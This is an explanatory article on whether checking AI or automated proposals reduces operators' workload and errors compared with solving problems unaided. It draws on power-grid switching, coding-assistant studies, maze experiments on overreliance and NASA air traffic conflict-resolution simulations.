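# Checking AI-proposed solutions versus solving from scratch: effects on operators' workload and errors

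## What does it mean to check a proposed solution instead of making one?

Computer systems increasingly produce complete solutions to problems that people used to work out themselves. For example, a program drafts a treatment plan or a software change, and a person decides whether to use it. The person's work shifts from generating a solution (working it out without first seeing one) to verifying it (judging whether a solution from elsewhere is safe and good enough to use). A proposal is a complete candidate solution that the person can accept, adjust or reject. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, began studying this kind of work decades before today's AI systems, largely in aviation and industrial control. They have mostly asked whether it reduces the person's workload and whether the person notices when the machine is wrong.

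### An overloaded power line

In an electricity grid, for example, current spreads over every path open to it, so the load on one line depends on which other lines are in service. A line that carries more than its rating can trip and push its load onto neighbouring lines, and in the worst case these failures cascade into a blackout. An operator who sees an overload coming can pay power stations to change their output, or can open and close circuit breakers to reroute the power. Switching is cheap because it uses breakers that the grid already has (Han, Xu and Hill, 2026, *Power Grid Topology Control*).

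The difficulty lies in the number of combinations. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) gives an upper limit of 2⁵³² configurations for one test grid. *Network Topology Optimisation*, a project of Britain's electricity system operator, NESO, reports that finding the best actions by hand becomes more complex once two or three are involved.

*Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) describes an example morning in a power grid control room. At 7:00 the operator sees in the forecast that an incident around 9:00 would overload lines in one area. Three corrective actions are available, and they take different amounts of time to work. A second area may have problems at 8:30, and the operator has only a couple of minutes to decide whether to take the one preventive action available there. The simulation may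 also be missing a new maintenance outage.

The operators whom Marot and colleagues describe solve such problems without a proposed solution. They explore possible actions mostly by hand, drawing on experience, and then test their choice in a simulation tool before using it. They therefore already verify solutions, but ones they found themselves. A proposal removes the search, along with whatever the operator would have learned about the state of the grid by searching.

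In another arrangement, the operator chooses among several options. *GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues) describes a program at TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator, that covers nine substations in a part of the grid with little spare capacity. Each evening, operators compare switching strategies for the next day in a table that shows the highest line loading for every hour and the number of substations to switch. The design can produce 20 to 30 strategies a day. The developers report that, in a first version, relatively simple strategies often cut the loading of congested lines by 10–20%, but the paper includes no measurements of operators' workload or errors. The developers also warn that a new set of strategies every day could overload operators, who must thoroughly understand an unfamiliar strategy before they can apply it. TenneT therefore started with a fixed shortlist,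 which the team revises less often, for example once a month.

In the arrangement of most interest here, the operator checks a single proposal. For example, the system might recommend opening a particular breaker at 8:45. The operator can approve this, reject it, or make a light adjustment, which changes a detail but keeps the overall plan, such as moving the switching to 8:30. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes advice of this kind, which a person can "accept, reject, or modify". In practice, the line between checking one proposal and choosing among several is thin, because an operator who receives a ranked list but looks only at the top entry is checking one proposal, even if the designers intended a choice.

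Finally, the automation may do the switching itself while the operator watches and steps in if something goes wrong. Grid switching mostly doesn't work this way yet. NESO found partly developed switching tools in operation at 13 transmission operators, but a support team usually runs the simulations and advises the control room.

### Levels, stages and consent

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, used the term supervisory control for work in which a person sets goals for an automated system, monitors it and corrects it, while the system does the direct control. In 1978 he and William Verplank set out a ten-level scale of ways a person and a computer can share a decision. The four arrangements fit onto a later version of the scale, from the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), as follows.

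| Arrangement | Who does what about the overload | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Solving unaided | The operator finds and carries out a switching action | 1 |
| Choosing among options | The computer offers a full set of actions, or narrows it to a few, and the operator picks | 2–3 |
| Checking one proposal | The computer suggests one action (4), or also carries it out if the operator approves (5) | 4–5 |
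| Watching automation act | The computer acts unless the operator vetoes in time (6), or acts and informs the operator to a lesser and lesser extent (7–10) | 6–10 |

The scale has no level for making small changes to a proposed solution. At level 5 the operator can only approve or withhold approval, while at level 4 the operator can still carry out the action by hand and so can change a detail. The National Research Council also cautioned that the levels are qualitative, so a system at level 6 is not twice as automated as one at level 3. It advised lower levels of automation for decisions with uncertain and risky consequences.

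A single number also doesn't show which part of the job the computer does. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens therefore divided the work into four stages that designers can automate to different degrees. On the grid, information acquisition means collecting readings from the lines, and information analysis means calculating that one of them will overload at 9:00. Decision selection means choosing a switching action, and action implementation means moving the breaker. A system that proposes actions for approval automates decision selection heavily and usually automates the two earlier stages as well.

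GridOptions searches for strategies using a fast, simplified calculation of power flows. The software that operators use in their regular work then recalculates the flows in full for the strategies that remain, which can reveal errors caused by the simplification. Neither calculation would reveal an outage missing from the grid model, and an operator who tests a proposal in a simulation with the same gap will see a reassuring result. Catching the problem requires knowledge from outside the system, such as a phone call from the maintenance crew. Viebahn and colleagues leave the final choice to the operator partly because the system may lack such information.

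Charles Billings, who studied cockpit automation at NASA, also distinguished management by consent from management by exception. Under management by consent, automation acts only after a person approves its proposal (level 5). Under management by exception, it acts unless the person stops it (level 6 is the clearest example). If the 8:30 problem absorbs the operator's whole attention, the proposal for the 9:00 overload waits under consent, perhaps for too long. Under exception, the breaker moves without anyone having examined the plan. An operator can also approve a proposal without checking it, so consent may be less safe than it looks. Researchers have tested how much airline pilots check proposals before approving them.

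### Workload, awareness and error

Workload is the mental and time demand a task places on a person. One simple formulation, which the National Research Council mentions, is the time a task requires divided by the time available. Suppose an operator has ten minutes. A search for a solution that needs twenty minutes gives a ratio of 2, and a check that needs eight gives 0.8, so only the check can be finished in time. The ratio doesn't measure how hard the work is, so researchers also ask people to rate their workload, or give them a second task, such as answering routine calls, and observe how far their performance on it drops.

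The standard questionnaire for rating workload is the NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. Its six scales cover mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and the person's own view of how well the task went. Many studies use only some of them. In *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* (2026), participants in a drone triage task rated mental demand, effort and frustration lower with an AI assistant than without one. Such ratings measure how demanding the work felt, and they could fall because the assistant took over tedious work or because people stopped checking it. Researchers can tell which happened only if they also measure errors.

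Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. Mica Endsley, who gave the term its usual definition, treats these as three levels. The grid operator notices that the load on a line is rising, understands that a maintenance outage has diverted power onto it, and foresees the overload at 9:00. AI proposals could weaken or strengthen this awareness. The National Research Council found fairly compelling evidence that people are less aware of changes made by another agent than of their own, which is a reason not to hand the search for a solution to the AI. It also held that automation can reduce workload enough that controllers can attend to the wider picture.

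Two related terms describe misplaced reliance. Automation bias is the tendency to use an automated system's output instead of finding and weighing information oneself. For example, an operator accepts the proposed action without opening the outage list. Complacency is poor monitoring caused by too much trust. For example, after months of sound proposals, an operator stops looking at the hourly loads before approving. Research suggests that the causes include the automation's past reliability and competing tasks.

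The resulting mistakes come in two forms. A commission error occurs when a person acts on wrong automated advice. For example, the operator approves a switching action that depends on a line that is out for maintenance, which overloads another line. An omission error occurs when a person fails to act because the automation gave no warning. For example, the forecast misses the 9:00 overload, no alert appears, and the operator does nothing although the meter readings are climbing.

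A checker can also err by rejecting sound proposals. Studies therefore need to measure both the detection rate, which is the share of flawed proposals that the checker recognises as flawed, and the false rejection rate, which is the share of sound proposals that the checker rejects. An operator who rejected everything would score 100% on both. To measure detection, researchers often use planted errors, which are flaws they add to proposals on purpose so that they know which proposals are wrong.

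The proportion of proposals that are flawed matters as much as the checker's detection rate or false-alarm rate. The National Research Council gives the example of a warning system that catches 99.9% of hazards and raises a false alarm in 5.9% of safe situations. If one situation in a thousand is hazardous, only about one alarm in sixty is genuine. Likewise, if one proposal in a thousand were flawed, an operator with the same rates would reject about 59 sound proposals for every flawed one rejected.

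### Compared with what?

Suppose that operators check 100 proposals, of which ten contain planted errors. They recognise six, replace them with good solutions, and let four through. The detection rate is 60%, but the figure does not reveal whether the proposals made the grid safer. If the same operators, working alone, would have chosen a harmful action in two of the 100 cases, the proposals doubled the number of harmful actions. If they would have done so in nine, the proposals cut it by more than half. A study in which everyone receives proposals cannot tell these situations apart, and it cannot show whether workload fell either. (Even with an unaided group the comparison holds only for the share of flaws that the researchers planted, which may be far above the share in real use.)

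A full comparison tests the person alone, the person checking proposals, and the system alone. Comparing the person checking proposals with the system alone shows what the human check contributes, which in this example is six harmful actions prevented. The proposals' contribution is the difference between how the person does with them and without them. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a review that pools many experiments, uses "augmentation" to mean that the person with AI does better than the person alone, and "synergy" to mean that the combination does better than either one alone. On average, the review did not find synergy.

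A trial in a Wisconsin court shows how easily a study could mislead if it left out decisions made without advice. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed bail hearings in which a judge saw an algorithm's recommendation in a random subset of cases. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30.1% of cases when the judge did not see it, and in 24.5% when the judge did. The advice therefore changed some decisions, but the rate of wrong decisions stayed the same. The algorithm alone tended to do worse than the judge, with or without advice, mainly because it would have demanded cash bail from too many people who would have stayed out of trouble. If the researchers had compared only the advised judge with the algorithm, they would have seen that the judge did better, but not that the advice had failed to improve the judge's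 accuracy.

Nobody can observe how a person on whom the judge imposed bail would have behaved if released without it, so the analysis could not count wrongly imposed bail directly. The number of people wrongly given bail equals the number who would have behaved well if released, minus the number the judge released who did behave well. Random assignment makes the first number, which is unknown, the same on average in both groups of cases, so subtracting one group's error rate from the other's cancels it. For the algorithm alone, which decided no real cases, Ben-Michael and colleagues could calculate only a range for the difference. Planting errors avoids this problem but makes a study somewhat less realistic.

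When the same people work with and without proposals, the unaided arm also has a weakness, because having used the proposals may change how people perform without them. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, call this a skilling effect and define it by comparison with people who never had the tool. They separately split the overall effect of assistance into an immediate effect, on first use, and a habituation effect, the further change after repeated use. Because the overall effect is the sum of the two, an initial benefit can hide a later decline. Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials they reviewed dealt with repeated exposure.

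The bail trial is open to this objection because it randomised cases, not judges, so each judge made "unaided" decisions in between aided ones. According to Wang and Baiocchi, earlier researchers tested for such carry-over and found none, but conceded that their test may have been too weak to detect it. Marot and colleagues rank over-reliance and loss of skill among the most damaging side effects of an assistant. If control-room operators have relied on proposals for a year, their performance on the day the tool is switched off is a poor guide to how they would have worked if they had never had it. Comparing against that performance could make the proposals look more useful than they are.

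## When is checking less work than solving?

Checking a proposal takes less work than solving the problem only if the checker can skip some of the solver's work. Checking a proposed switching action takes about five steps, and solving the problem unaided involves most of them too.

| Step | Checking a proposal to open a breaker at 8:45 | Solving unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the situation | See which line will overload, when and why | The same |
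| Read the proposal | Work out what the action changes and what it assumes | Not needed |
| Test it against constraints | Simulate the action and look for overloads | The same, for each action the operator seriously considers |
| Look for what is missing | Ask whether the data leave out an outage or a crew at work | The same, though the search itself may reveal such gaps |
| Compare it with alternatives | Ask whether another action would be cheaper or safer | Most of the work of the search |

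Checking saves work because the operator tests one action instead of several and skips most of the comparison. It also adds the effort of reading a plan that the operator did not make. Understanding the situation takes the same effort either way, but it is easier to skip when there is a proposal. For example, an operator must know which line is in trouble to find a switching action, but can approve a proposed one without knowing.

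The steps also differ in how much effort they need. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) notes that readers checking scientific work can do some parts by skimming, while others require deep engagement with the argument's logic. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) summarises a study of 22 professional analysts who first checked what an AI tool had done, then considered whether the result made sense once something looked off. If nothing looks off in a flawed proposal, people may never check whether it makes sense.

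People who check a proposal against their own solution have already done much of the work of solving. Programmers in *Grounded Copilot* (2022), a study of an AI coding assistant, often judged a suggestion by how well it matched a solution they already had in mind, so the suggestion mostly saved them typing. One programmer immediately rejected a suggestion because they strongly preferred a different way of structuring the code, which was a false rejection if the code was correct. Another suggestion handled a special case that the same programmer would probably have forgotten, so a proposal can sometimes help a person find what their own solution is missing.

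### Flaws that a simulation can and cannot expose

Software can do much of the testing against constraints. On the grid, a power-flow calculation shows whether any line would carry more than its rating and whether any voltage would leave its permitted range, for example 95% to 105% of nominal. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes GridDebugAgent, a program built on a language model, which proposes a correction, reruns the calculation and tries again until no violations remain or it reaches its attempt limit. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) finds that this kind of validation is becoming a central design principle for AI agents in power systems. Some of these agents still leave the final decision to human dispatchers.

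A proposal that passes such a test can still be wrong about anything the simulation leaves out, such as a maintenance crew that nobody has entered in the data. A disturbance on the European grid on 4 November 2006 involved both kinds of flaw, although the operators were working out their own solutions. The German operator E.ON Netz had brought forward a planned line outage. According to a timeline from EPRG (2024), an energy policy research group at Cambridge, E.ON's staff concluded from experience at 9:30 pm that the grid would stay secure. They did not run the standard calculation of whether it could survive losing any one further element, and a later analysis showed that it could not. At 10:07 pm a neighbouring operator, RWE, asked E.ON to act on a heavily loaded line. Again without running a simulation, E.ON's staff chose a switching action that they expected to cut the current by 80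 amperes, but it rose.

A calculation would probably have exposed both mistakes. It would have helped less with the line between the two companies, where the protection devices had different settings on each side. E.ON's dispatchers did not know this. The *Interim Report* (2006) by UCTE, then the association of grid operators in continental Europe, calls the information critical because the flow on the line was very high. A simulation that used E.ON's setting for both sides could have shown a safety margin that did not exist.

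In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent produced correct code, code with a defect that made automated checks fail, or code with a defect that the checks missed. Participants readily identified the defects that made checks fail but often missed the others, while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and some misread evidence of the defect when they had it. Participants may have taken the passed checks as reassurance about things the checks did not cover.

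### Is the proposal valid, or is it the best?

Even when all the relevant information is available, some questions about a proposal take much less work to answer than others. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) draws a comparison with NP-complete problems in computer science. No known method solves these quickly in every case, but anyone who has a solution can check it quickly. A maze is a simpler example. Finding a way through may take a long search, but checking a path that is already drawn only requires following it to make sure it crosses no wall.

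Now suppose the maze has three exits and the task is to find the one with the shortest route from the start. A path to one exit shows that the exit can be reached, but gives no information about the other two. Fok and Weld conjecture that people who saw only this path would gain little, but that people who saw the shortest path to each exit would do better than either they or the AI could alone.

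If the grid data are complete, one simulation can show whether a switching action is feasible, meaning that it keeps every line within its limits. To know whether the action is optimal, the operator has to consider the alternatives. Leyli-abadi and colleagues suggest letting operators enter their own actions and compare them with the recommended ones. This would make the comparison easier, but the operator would first have to think of those actions, which is part of the work the AI's proposal was supposed to save. An operator with little time may reasonably settle for any safe action and check only feasibility.

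Operators can also easily confirm that a proposed solution is feasible, but not that no feasible solution exists. Fok and Weld point out that an illegal path through a maze doesn't prove that the maze has no legal one. Likewise, a harmful switching action doesn't prove that no good one exists. If the system recommends paying power stations because no switching action would work, the operator has no quick way to check that claim.

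### How much time does a check save, and how many errors does it leave?

The time saved depends partly on how often the operator rejects a proposal and has to start again. Let Tv be the time to check a proposal, q the share of proposals that the operator rejects, Tr the time to redo a rejected case, and Tg the time to solve the problem unaided. On average, checking saves time when

Tv + q·Tr < Tg

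If an operator rejects half of the proposals, and redoing a rejected case takes as long as solving it unaided, checking saves time only when it takes less than half as long as solving. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (2023) derives a similar rule for AI coding assistants that also counts the time programmers spend editing accepted suggestions. Under this rule, an assistant should withhold a suggestion if its chance of acceptance is below a threshold that depends on how long checking, editing and writing take. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which human effort is lowest for routine tasks with good tests and highest for novel tasks whose results are hard to verify.

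Checking time (Tv) is easy to underestimate because people sometimes keep checking a suggestion after accepting it. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2022), when programmers accepted a suggestion and put off thinking about it, they checked it immediately afterwards 53.2% of the time. Some who had already checked a suggestion before accepting it checked it again. Counting that extra time raised the average checking time for such suggestions by more than three quarters.

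The errors that remain require a second formula. Let p be the share of proposals that are flawed, d the detection rate, f the false rejection rate, and h the share of cases that the person gets wrong when solving unaided. Then

residual error = p(1 − d) + [p·d + (1 − p)·f]·h

Here p(1 − d) is the share of cases in which the person accepts a flawed proposal. The part in square brackets is q, the share of proposals the person rejects, rightly or wrongly. The person redoes these cases and gets a share h of them wrong.

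Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of proposals are flawed, the operator rejects 10% of sound ones, and the operator's own error rate is 4%. Solving or redoing a case takes six minutes.

| Way of working | Average time per case | Cases that end in an error |
|---|---|---|
| Solving unaided | 6 minutes | 4.0% |
| Two-minute check, d = 60% | 2.75 minutes | 2.5% |
| Half-minute check, d = 20% | about 1.1 minutes | 4.4% |
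| Accepting every proposal unread | none | 5.0% |

The two-minute check saves more than half of the operator's time and also reduces errors. The half-minute check saves much more time but leaves more errors than solving unaided. An operator who detects fewer than about 29% of flaws would make fewer mistakes by solving unaided. The operator is unlikely to notice the extra errors, because the half-minute check saves almost five minutes on an average case and adds only about four errors per thousand cases.

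The time also varies widely around the average. With the two-minute check, the operator spends two minutes if the proposal is acceptable and eight if it isn't. If a line will overload in seven minutes, an operator working alone would finish in time, but one who has to reject a proposal first would not.

When flawed proposals are rare, even the two-minute check can increase errors. If one proposal in 200 were flawed, checking would leave errors in about 0.6% of cases, compared with 0.5% if the operator accepted every proposal unread. The operator would introduce more errors by redoing sound proposals than they would remove by catching flawed ones. This is one argument for having a person check only some proposals.

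The formula assumes that all errors are equally severe. If a missed flaw can black out a city while the operator's own mistakes only waste money, 2.5% may be worse than 4%. The formula also assumes that the person's errors are independent of the system's, but a case that misleads the system may also be hard for a person. Finally, it assumes that people redo a rejected case as reliably as if they had never seen the proposal.

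*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) gives some reason to doubt the last two assumptions. The researchers tested people on 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. Seeing the model's top two answers raised people's accuracy well above the unaided level on the 46 questions the model had answered correctly, but produced no meaningful gain on the 76 it had answered wrongly. People who answered parts of a question without seeing the model's answers did not show this difference. In the illustration, if the operator got 20% rather than 4% of the flawed cases wrong when redoing them, the two-minute check would leave errors in 3.0% of cases.

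A single detection rate can also be misleading, because people catch some flaws more easily than others. Suppose that 3% of proposals would overload a line and 2% depend on missing data, and that the operator catches all of the first group and none of the second. The detection rate, d, is then 60%. If software removes the overloads before the operator sees the proposals, the share of flawed proposals, p, falls from 5% to 2%, but d falls to zero. The operator's check now removes no errors and adds a few through false rejections. Using a detection rate measured before the software was installed would therefore overestimate how many errors the check removes.

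### Do people check more when checking is easier?

People choose how carefully to check, so the length of a check isn't fixed as it is in the illustration. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. They tested this in five online experiments with 731 people. Participants decided which of four exits a maze led to, with a suggestion from a simulated AI that was usually right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw a highlighted path to it. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. The researchers measured overreliance, the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

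Among people who saw only the AI's suggestion, overreliance was higher in medium mazes than in easy ones. The highlighted path made no clear difference in easy or medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in hard mazes, which measured 50 squares by 50. This fits the argument, because following a path across a small maze takes about as much effort as solving it, whereas in a large maze the path saves a long search.

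In both medium and hard mazes, participants accepted more wrong suggestions when the path was a written list of directions ("left, up, right") than when it was highlighted. In an exploratory test, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. Participants also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. In the last experiment, participants were willing to give up more pay for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in easy ones.

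If this holds at work, making a check easier could both save time and catch more flaws, while people might skip a check that takes nearly as much work as solving. However, the mazes favoured checking because everything participants needed was on the screen and every error was a visible crossing of a wall. The experiments had no equivalent of the missing maintenance crew. The stakes were also low.

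Fok and Weld argue more generally that explanations help people decide better only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. Many explanations instead describe how the AI reached its answer. For example, an AI might highlight the enthusiastic phrases in a film review to explain why it judged the review positive. But the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible, so the reader still has to read the whole review to check the answer. A wrong explanation may also lead a person to reject a correct answer.

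In support, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier research. In the five where they judged that the explanation made the answer verifiable, people working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three, they did, but showing only the AI's answer and stated confidence helped just as much. However, Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations counted as verifiable, and did so after the results had been published.

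Their argument holds even when the AI is usually wrong. In one of their examples, a person who classifies 80% of images correctly works with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. If the person can always tell whether the AI is right, together they classify 82% correctly. The error formula gives the same result (p = 90%, d = 100%, f = 0 and h = 20%). The time condition is much harder to meet, because the person rejects nine proposals in ten and would have to check each one in less than a tenth of the time it takes to classify an image.

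Recent tests with real AI output have had mixed results. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, asked 125 students to judge AI-written solutions to school mathematics problems. Students who saw the solutions as ordinary text judged 73.5% correctly, and those who saw them as interactive diagrams judged 85.6% correctly. The text group averaged 64.7 seconds per solution and the diagram group 57.9, but this difference was not statistically significant. Nine of every ten solutions were wrong, so a student who called all of them wrong would have scored 90%. The difference in locating errors is more convincing, because the diagram group traced 85.2% of errors to the right step and the text group 66.1%. However, the paper gives the same test statistic for accuracy, error location and time, which suggests a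 reporting mistake.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied people checking the answers of an AI agent that searches the web. In an early test with 12 people, participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when they used a flowchart of the agent's process, and 65% when they used a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who wrongly accepted an answer often said the process had seemed reasonable. But the list took longer to use, and the test did not balance the tasks between designs.

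The researchers then built the list into a new interface and tested it with 12 other people. The average time to recognise a wrong answer fell from 271 to 230 seconds, but overall accuracy barely changed (72.9% without the interface and 77.1% with it). When people accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the interface, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 without it. With so few participants, all of these figures are uncertain.

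Participants often checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. One said they could check individual facts but not whether the agent's search had been complete. Many judged the answer by doing the task in the browser, so they ended up solving it themselves. Several wanted an easier way to check, because they would not make that effort in everyday life.

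## Does checking proposals lighten the load in control rooms and cockpits?

Air traffic controllers face a problem much like the grid operator's. They must keep aircraft at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. When two aircraft are on course to break both limits at once, which controllers call a conflict, someone has to change one aircraft's path without creating a conflict with a third. NASA has compared how controllers and pilots perform when they check proposed solutions to conflicts and when they work out solutions themselves.

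NASA ran its first experiment of this kind in 2007, when forecasters expected US air traffic to triple by 2025 and some researchers argued that controllers' workload limited how many aircraft the airspace could hold. *Analysis of human and automated separation assurance at varying traffic levels* (Homola, 2008) describes the experiment, which used an algorithm by Heinz Erzberger of NASA's Ames Research Center.

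The algorithm first chooses which of the two aircraft should move and ranks the manoeuvres it could make. It turns the top-ranked manoeuvre into a detailed route, allowing for atmospheric conditions and the aircraft's performance, and tests whether the aircraft could fly it. Then it checks that the new route ends the conflict without creating another. If the route fails either test, the algorithm tries the next manoeuvre. In this experiment it tried turns before changes of altitude. Controllers therefore saw only proposals that had passed both tests.

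### Normal, double and triple traffic

The nine participants were four retired controllers with more than 20 years' experience, four recent aviation graduates who were also private pilots, and one student preparing to apply for controller training. They worked in two modes. In the manual mode, software detected the conflicts and the participant built a new route with a planning tool. In the interactive mode, the participant could also ask for the algorithm's proposal, then accept, modify or reject it. For comparison, NASA ran the same traffic in an automated mode, in which the algorithm resolved conflicts without a person.

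Participants had some automated help even in the manual mode. In both modes, the display highlighted aircraft in conflict and dimmed the rest, and the researchers told participants to trust the detection completely because it was 100% accurate. The modes differed only in whether participants could ask for the algorithm's proposals, so the comparison isolates the effect of the proposals well.

Participants handled about 30 aircraft at a time at normal traffic, 60 at double and 90 at triple. Conflicts increase faster than traffic because any two aircraft can conflict, and going from 30 aircraft to 60 raises the number of pairs from 435 to 1,770. The researchers therefore aimed for about 8 conflicts in a half-hour run at normal traffic, 32 at double and 72 at triple, although one triple-traffic scenario had only 61.

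Each participant did twelve runs, two for every combination of mode and traffic level. Everyone did them in the same order, which balanced the modes so that none gained from coming later, when people had more practice. At triple traffic, for example, the manual runs came third and tenth and the interactive runs sixth and seventh.

Participants rated their workload from 1 to 7 every five minutes, and rated their peak workload after each run. A loss of separation means two aircraft came closer together than the limits allow.

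| Traffic | Mode | Losses of separation per run | Average workload | Peak workload, rated after the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Manual | 0.06 | 1.05 | 1.28 |
| | Interactive | 0.06 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| | Automated | 0 | – | – |
| Double | Manual | 1.81 | 2.57 | 4.39 |
| | Interactive | 0.56 | 2.06 | 3.17 |
| | Automated | 1.00 | – | – |
| Triple | Manual | 28.19 | 5.12 | 6.94 |
| | Interactive | 4.13 | 2.88 | 4.89 |
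| | Automated | 3.50 | – | – |

At triple traffic, the proposals cut average workload from 5.12 to 2.88 and reduced losses of separation by about 85%. The manual mode was close to unworkable. Participants broke off manual runs four times, and one retired controller gave up in both manual runs. Most of the analysis leaves this person out, so it probably understates how hard the manual mode was.

At double traffic, the evidence for a lower workload is weaker. The difference in peak workload rated after the run was statistically significant, but the difference in average workload was not. Losses of separation fell significantly.

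At normal traffic, the proposals made no difference to workload because participants had almost none to begin with. They faced only a few conflicts in half an hour and had no other duties. In an earlier NASA simulation, in which participants also did many of a controller's other tasks, average workload at normal traffic was nearly 4, whereas in the 2007 experiment it rarely rose above 1. So resolving conflicts may account for only a small part of a controller's workload today, and proposals can reduce only that part.

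The proposals also led to shorter detours when traffic was heavy. At triple traffic, a turn planned by hand added an average of 11.6 nautical miles to the flight, compared with 5.7 in the interactive mode. Homola suggests that people without proposals resorted to more extreme turns to make sure aircraft stayed apart. At normal traffic, the manual mode seemed to save distance, but some participants had been shortening routes as a favour, which the instructions did not allow.

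### How much checking did the controllers do?

Homola doesn't report how long participants took to resolve a conflict, but the counts allow an estimate. In the interactive mode at triple traffic, participants attempted 109 resolutions per run on average, or about one every 16 seconds. In that time they had to pick the next conflict, ask for a proposal, judge it and send it to the aircraft.

Participants were slower in the manual mode. Dividing the total delay to aircraft by the average delay per instruction gives roughly 49 instructions per run in the manual mode and 94 in the interactive mode, or about 37 seconds per instruction without proposals and 19 with them. The estimate is rough because delays in the manual mode varied widely between participants. It suggests that people used much of the time they saved to deal with conflicts they would otherwise not have reached, which helps explain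 why losses of separation fell so sharply.

A few seconds leave little time for a thorough check. The participants' use of the algorithm suggests that they also made fewer changes as traffic grew.

| Traffic | Resolutions for which participants used the algorithm | Proposals they modified | Acceptability rating (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 73% | 9.2% | 6.61 |
| Double | 86% | 6.6% | 6.28 |
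| Triple | 96% | 2.9% | 5.72 |

Participants liked the proposals less at triple traffic than at normal traffic, yet modified a smaller share of them. Homola suggests they were using the algorithm to save time and may have found its proposals acceptable out of necessity. Frustration with the heavy traffic could also have lowered the ratings. Either way, a low modification rate is poor evidence that people thought the proposals were good.

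It is also unclear how much of the fall in workload came from easier checking and how much from less checking. Planted errors would have helped separate the two, but the experiment included none. It measured losses of separation, not flawed proposals, so it gives no detection rate.

The automated mode gives a rough idea of what the human check contributed. At double traffic, people with proposals had fewer losses of separation than the algorithm alone (0.56 per run compared with 1.00), but at triple traffic they had slightly more (4.13 compared with 3.50). The algorithm's figures come from only two runs at each traffic level, with two losses in total at double traffic and seven at triple. People could also resolve conflicts up to 12 minutes ahead, while the algorithm was limited to eight, which could by itself explain their advantage at double traffic. The proposals clearly helped people,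 but it is much less certain that human checking improved on the algorithm's solutions.

### Controllers with other work to do

A later experiment by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) found no change in controllers' workload when they were given proposed resolutions. Hah, Willems and colleagues (2013), in *Human Factors Evaluation of Conflict Resolution Advisories in the En Route Domain*, had twelve working controllers handle simulated traffic with and without the proposals. The controllers also spoke to pilots by radio and handed aircraft over to neighbouring sectors. They mostly rated the tool favourably and solved potential conflicts quickly when they had it, but it did not change the time or distance that aircraft flew.

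Controllers' other duties may explain part of the difference from NASA's result, since resolving conflicts was the whole job in NASA's experiment. If resolving conflicts took up a fifth of a controller's time, a tool that halved that time would free only a tenth of the total, which could easily fail to show up in a workload rating.

The FAA's tool also showed its proposal later, once the controller had begun to enter an instruction. By then the controller had probably noticed the conflict and decided which aircraft to move, so the proposal could save less of the work of understanding the situation and searching for a solution.

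Some proposals created extra work. By convention, eastbound aircraft fly at odd altitudes (in thousands of feet) and westbound aircraft at even ones. Hah and colleagues describe how controllers worked around advice to use an altitude that was wrong for the direction of flight. NASA's algorithm in the 2007 experiment did not account for the same convention. Its conflict test would accept a wrong altitude if the aircraft stayed clear of all others, so a controller who cared about the convention had to check for it.

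### Automating more of the job

NASA's next two experiments, both described in *A Controller-in-the-Loop Simulation* (Homola, Prevot and colleagues, 2010), largely removed controllers' checks of the software's solutions. In the 2008 experiment, software managed the aircraft's routes, while controllers dealt with unusual events, last-minute conflicts, and pilot requests passed on by the software. Workload was generally low, and the software resolved 98% of the conflicts it handled in advance, but a quarter of the last-minute conflicts remained unresolved.

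In the 2010 experiment, the software again sent most solutions directly to the aircraft. It referred a conflict to the controller if its solution needed a turn of more than 31 degrees or an altitude change of more than 2,200 feet. The controller could then work out another solution or run the algorithm again. This arrangement is close to management by exception. At roughly 1.5 and 2 times normal traffic, over 99% of conflicts ended safely and workload was manageable in most situations, although some losses of separation still occurred. Workload was low largely because nobody examined most of the solutions, so these results do not show that checking takes little effort.

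In 2012, NASA ran a two-week simulation in which controllers managed five neighbouring sectors under four arrangements (Mercer, Homola and colleagues, *Human-Automation Cooperation for Separation Assurance in Future NextGen Environments*). The arrangements represented successive stages of NextGen, the US programme to modernise air traffic control, with more of the work automated at each stage. Overall performance was best at the most automated stage, though losses of separation still happened.

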